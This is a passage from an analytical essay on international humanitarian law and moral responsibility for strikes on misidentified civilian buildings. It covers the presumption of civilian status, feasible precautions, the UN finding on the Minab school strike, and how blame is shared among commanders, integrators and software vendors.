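The treaty sets two presumptions for cases of doubt. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, if attackers doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian building for military action, they must presume that it isn't. The treaty gives schools, homes and places of worship as examples of such buildings. Just Security argues that a working school in session is not a doubtful case.

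That is right for anyone who knows the building is a school. But planners who read "naval facility" in a database may have no doubts, and then the presumption doesn't apply. It protects a misidentified school only if someone has looked closely enough to doubt the database entry.

The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. When the United Kingdom ratified it in 1998, the government declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The threshold matters a great deal when the list of targets is long. A commander who attacks 1,000 buildings, each with a 95% chance of being military, should expect about 50 of them to be civilian, even if each decision looks reasonable by itself.

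### Whom the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel didn't sign, so the treaty didn't bind any of them in the 2026 war. All three still have duties under customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the customary duty to verify in almost the same words as Article 57. Whether the presumptions are also customary law is less settled.

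Until July 2023, the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, and that nothing prevented commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. The 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

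The revision doesn't require a particular level of certainty. Commanders must decide in good faith, and they may rely on other people's information. In the manual's example of a long-distance attack, a commander may depend on aerial reconnaissance and intelligence units. This is realistic, since a commander can't visit every target. But an old database entry also "indicates" that a building is military. The new presumption therefore does little to stop an attack based on an outdated entry unless the commander must also check the entry's age.

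### Judging a commander by what was known

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what investigators find later. A well-known precedent is the 1948 trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway during his retreat because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They never came. The judges acquitted him on this charge because the danger, as he saw it, could have justified the decision.

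"Reasonably available" information includes both what the commander already had and what a sensible person in that position would have asked for. The 2019 note about Minab was probably available in this sense to a planner who had access to the other system and knew that it existed, but it wasn't available to the ship's crew.

NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after its aircrew were given the wrong target. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also concluded that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. But the committee also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. A leader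 may therefore have a good defence to a criminal charge over one strike and still have failed to set up a system that would have caught the error.

### When the attacker sets the timetable

In its 1998 declarations, the United Kingdom defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking account of all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This common definition leaves open whether attackers can cite circumstances they created.

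*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between inherent and induced shortages of time. The shortage is inherent when officers are warned of a nuclear attack, since a missile typically arrives in under 30 minutes. It is induced when superiors press their staff to keep up with the software. Anonymous officers told +972 Magazine that this had happened in Israel, and the paper concludes that the practice they described breaches the duty of precaution. By the same reasoning, a headquarters that chose the opening day of a war couldn't use its own deadline as an excuse for skipping checks.

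They also argue that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking impermissible targets, because about 10% of Lavender's identifications were reportedly wrong. But by that standard, every large air campaign would be unlawful. An army that attacks 100 targets with a 10% error rate is almost certain to hit at least one wrong target, and so is an army that attacks 1,000 targets with a 1% error rate. A better test is whether the army made the feasible checks on each target. At a 10% error rate, a longer review would probably have caught many of the errors.

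The attacker also has a serious case. Surprise is a military consideration, and losing it may lead to deaths if the enemy launches missiles first. The law doesn't require a state to employ a certain number of reviewers or buy the best sensors. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams existed as a matter of policy. If cutting them were enough to break the law, a state would be legally safer never creating such teams.

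Human Rights Watch views the cuts differently, arguing that if changes to the targeting process reduced oversight, this suggests a breakdown in safeguards the United States had built up over recent years. Current and former officials told Asia Times that the harm-reduction policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, who called in thousands of strikes for US special operations forces, told The Intercept (2026) that outdated imagery was common but only a starting point. He said targeteers were supposed to corroborate it and examine the target again as close to real time as possible. Bryant later worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, so he isn't neutral about the value of such work, but he is describing ordinary targeting practice.

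The need for surprise can justify the date of an attack without justifying every target on the list. A headquarters whose reviewers are cut from ten to one can still verify some targets, but not as many, so the lawful response is probably to shorten the list. If the target is a fixed building, the attacker would have to explain what would have been lost by spending a few minutes checking a recent image.

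People can disagree about what was feasible even after an investigation. In March 2017 the US-led coalition in Syria bombed a school near Mansoura that was sheltering displaced families. According to The American Prospect (2026), the US investigation found that the coalition had taken "all feasible precautions". A UN commission found the opposite, holding that evidence of civilians living there "should have been readily available to the coalition's targeting team" (quoted by Hunt, in *UN*). The coalition was judging its own conduct with access to its own files, while the commission was independent but had to work largely from outside.

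### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran faced the same difficulty in 2026. The UN Human Rights Council had set it up in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters, and its three experts later also examined the war. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) dates their report to 14 September.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the school building was "the intended point of impact". A precisely aimed attack can still be legally indiscriminate, because the term includes attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective. Aiming two accurate missiles at a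 school meets that definition if the school has no military use, and the mission found no evidence that this one had any.

According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, not just negligently, in failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The distinction matters because a careless mistake can breach the duty to verify without being a war crime. Human Rights Watch describes war crimes as serious violations that individuals commit deliberately or recklessly. In March, Amnesty International (2026) had used the weaker term "gross negligence" for an attack by people who failed to recognise the school.

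The US military has taken a narrower view of war crimes. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military said that the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts" and that none of the personnel knew they were striking a medical facility. A critique in Just Security points out that the investigators made no specific findings about war crimes in their report and never analysed the legal meaning of "intention".

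According to the mission's report, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the earlier press accounts. The database entry could also have been outdated, and the combination might have been worse than either alone, because a fresh report about a person can make a target look current even though nobody has looked at the building. Even if a commander had been there, attackers would still have had to weigh the expected harm to civilians, which they couldn't do properly without knowing that the building was full of children.

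The White House and the State Department rejected the report. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The State Department, noting that the administration had withdrawn from the council, said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither reply addressed what the United States had done to verify the target. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but that does not address the accusation of recklessness.

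The mission's findings aren't legally binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's. It interviewed 73 people for the whole report and used satellite images, videos and an analysis of the weapons. This is good evidence about what hit the school and whether the building was recognisable as a school, but much weaker evidence about what American officers knew, because the United States didn't answer the mission's requests for information and meetings.

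The finding of recklessness depends mainly on what the commanders knew. CNN's report that they bypassed warnings about old intelligence would support the finding, but the mission may have relied on that same report, in which case it isn't independent confirmation. The finding that the United States failed to do everything feasible depends less on inside information, because a recent image of the school would have been easy to get.

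### Responsibility before the decision

Courts usually ask what someone knew when they acted. Jeroen van den Hoven, who wrote about people working with expert systems (an early kind of decision-support software), argued that moral responsibility often lies earlier. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for acting on a false belief only if they could reasonably have believed something else.
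2. People who work inside such a system learn about the situation almost entirely through it, cannot inspect its reasoning, and often have to act quickly.
3. They are free to reject an output, but have no reasons to give for doing so and couldn't defend the decision if it turned out badly.
4. They therefore have little room to believe otherwise, and it is unfair to blame them for the belief.
5. But somebody designed this position and somebody accepted it, and both could have foreseen what it would be like.

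Van den Hoven calls people in this position "epistemically enslaved". He calls the earlier duty "meta-task responsibility", the duty to ensure in advance that one can do the job without causing harm.

The second step is the easiest to challenge, and the philosopher Emma Rooksby disputed in 2009 that users of expert systems are enslaved in this way. The step describes an isolated Patriot crew quite well, but not a commander who has time, a telephone and access to the original reports. The fifth step also applies unequally, because a general can refuse to work from undated summaries, while a 20-year-old sailor can hardly refuse a watch.

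Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) complicates the fourth step. She imagines a doctor who harms premature babies by giving them too much oxygen. The doctor doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, but would have known from reading a recent medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read it a "benighting act", a choice that leaves a person ignorant later.

She and van den Hoven both look to the earlier choice, but van den Hoven treats the later belief as excusable, while on the culpable-ignorance view the doctor's ignorance may not excuse the injuries. Gideon Rosen points out that if ignorance is blameworthy only because of an earlier failure, and that failure was also due to ignorance, we have to keep looking further back until we find somebody who knowingly did wrong. Often there may be no such person. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders who bypassed warnings out of expediency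 come close to knowingly doing wrong.

### Four people who each did their job

Suppose the sheds near the port did hold missile parts when an analyst recorded them, and a furniture maker moved in two years later. An integrator, the engineer who connects the database to the headquarters' software, transferred every field in the specification, but the specification didn't include the date of the last observation. The vendor's program correctly ranked the site by its recorded function. A commander read the brief, applied the rules of engagement and approved the attack, which killed nine carpenters.

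| | Accepted or designed the position | Avoidable ignorance | Integration and supply | Command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | Only for staying silent if they knew nobody rechecked entries | Little, since the entry was true when written | Little | Answers to the commander for the entry |
| Commander | For agreeing to decide without dates | Yes, since asking for the date takes a minute | Less than on the other views | Full |
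| Integrator | For building a picture without dates | Yes, if the missing date was easy to notice | Much | Answers to the commander, if in the armed forces |
| Vendor | For a screen with no way back to the source | Yes, if it knew users took entries to be current | Much | Outside the chain of command |

The argument for moving responsibility towards integrators and vendors is that they decide what a commander can see. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) argues that private firms now help to produce the knowledge behind military decisions by choosing which data to include and what to display as urgent. Responsibility remains but is harder to locate, because the firm doesn't authorise attacks and the officer who does sees only what the firm's software displays. The article recommends keeping records of how outputs were produced and naming the people who review, challenge and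 override them.

Victims have little chance of holding a vendor liable in American courts. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths resulted from combat. Under a separate rule from 1988, a contractor generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The vendor in the example might satisfy all three conditions, even though it could have asked why the specification included no dates.

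Vendors can fairly reply that they don't choose the data, the targets or the time for review. Central Command's staff also had ways to find out that Maven wouldn't flag old intelligence. But if a vendor learns that its customers are relying on a function its system lacks, telling them takes very little effort, and keeping quiet is hard to defend.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, insists that the commander remains responsible throughout. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could work safely without her. Filler warns that layers of software and confidence scores can let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own decision. He also distinguishes traceability from accountability, since a log can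 show how an output arose but doesn't make anyone answerable for the deaths.

This is a moral and professional standard, stricter than criminal law. A court can convict commanders for their subordinates' crimes only in limited circumstances, such as when the commanders knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Perhaps nobody in the furniture case committed a crime. The navy's rule works partly because losing a command is a much lighter penalty than prison.

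None of these views requires the four people to divide a fixed amount of blame. The integrator left out the date, but that doesn't make the commander less responsible for failing to ask about it. But even if all four had been as careful as their jobs required, none of them had the job of finding out whether the entry was still true. Whoever assigned the tasks is responsible for that gap. Van den Hoven would blame that person for designing the position, and Filler would blame them for building a bad organisation. In most armed forces, that person would be a more senior commander or a defence ministry official, who may never have heard of the compound.

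### Better choices with better software

Decision support can also help commanders act well. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which is cautious about military AI, accepts that software could help people comply with the law by gathering and analysing information about civilians more quickly and widely. Filler goes further, arguing that a commander who refuses a more precise tool to keep the decision purely human may be accepting avoidable deaths for the sake of a clear conscience.

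Suppose a target list contains 50 outdated entries for buildings that civilians now use. Reviewers catch 60% of them on their own and 90% with software that compares each entry with recent images. The software therefore cuts the number of these buildings left on the list from 20 to five. A commander who knew this and refused to use the software would need a very good reason for leaving the other 15 on the list.

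The argument depends on such figures, and nobody has published any for the tools in use. Amoroso and colleagues also point out that checking an AI system's output takes time, which can cancel out the time the system saves. Filler himself warns against mistaking consistency for moral judgement, because a system can follow its rules perfectly even where they no longer make sense.

A good tool also makes the legal duty more demanding, because which checks are feasible depends on the means available. Checking a thousand targets is impractical when each one takes an analyst an hour, but it becomes feasible when software can do most of the work overnight. A commander who has such software and doesn't use it will find it harder to claim that there was no time.
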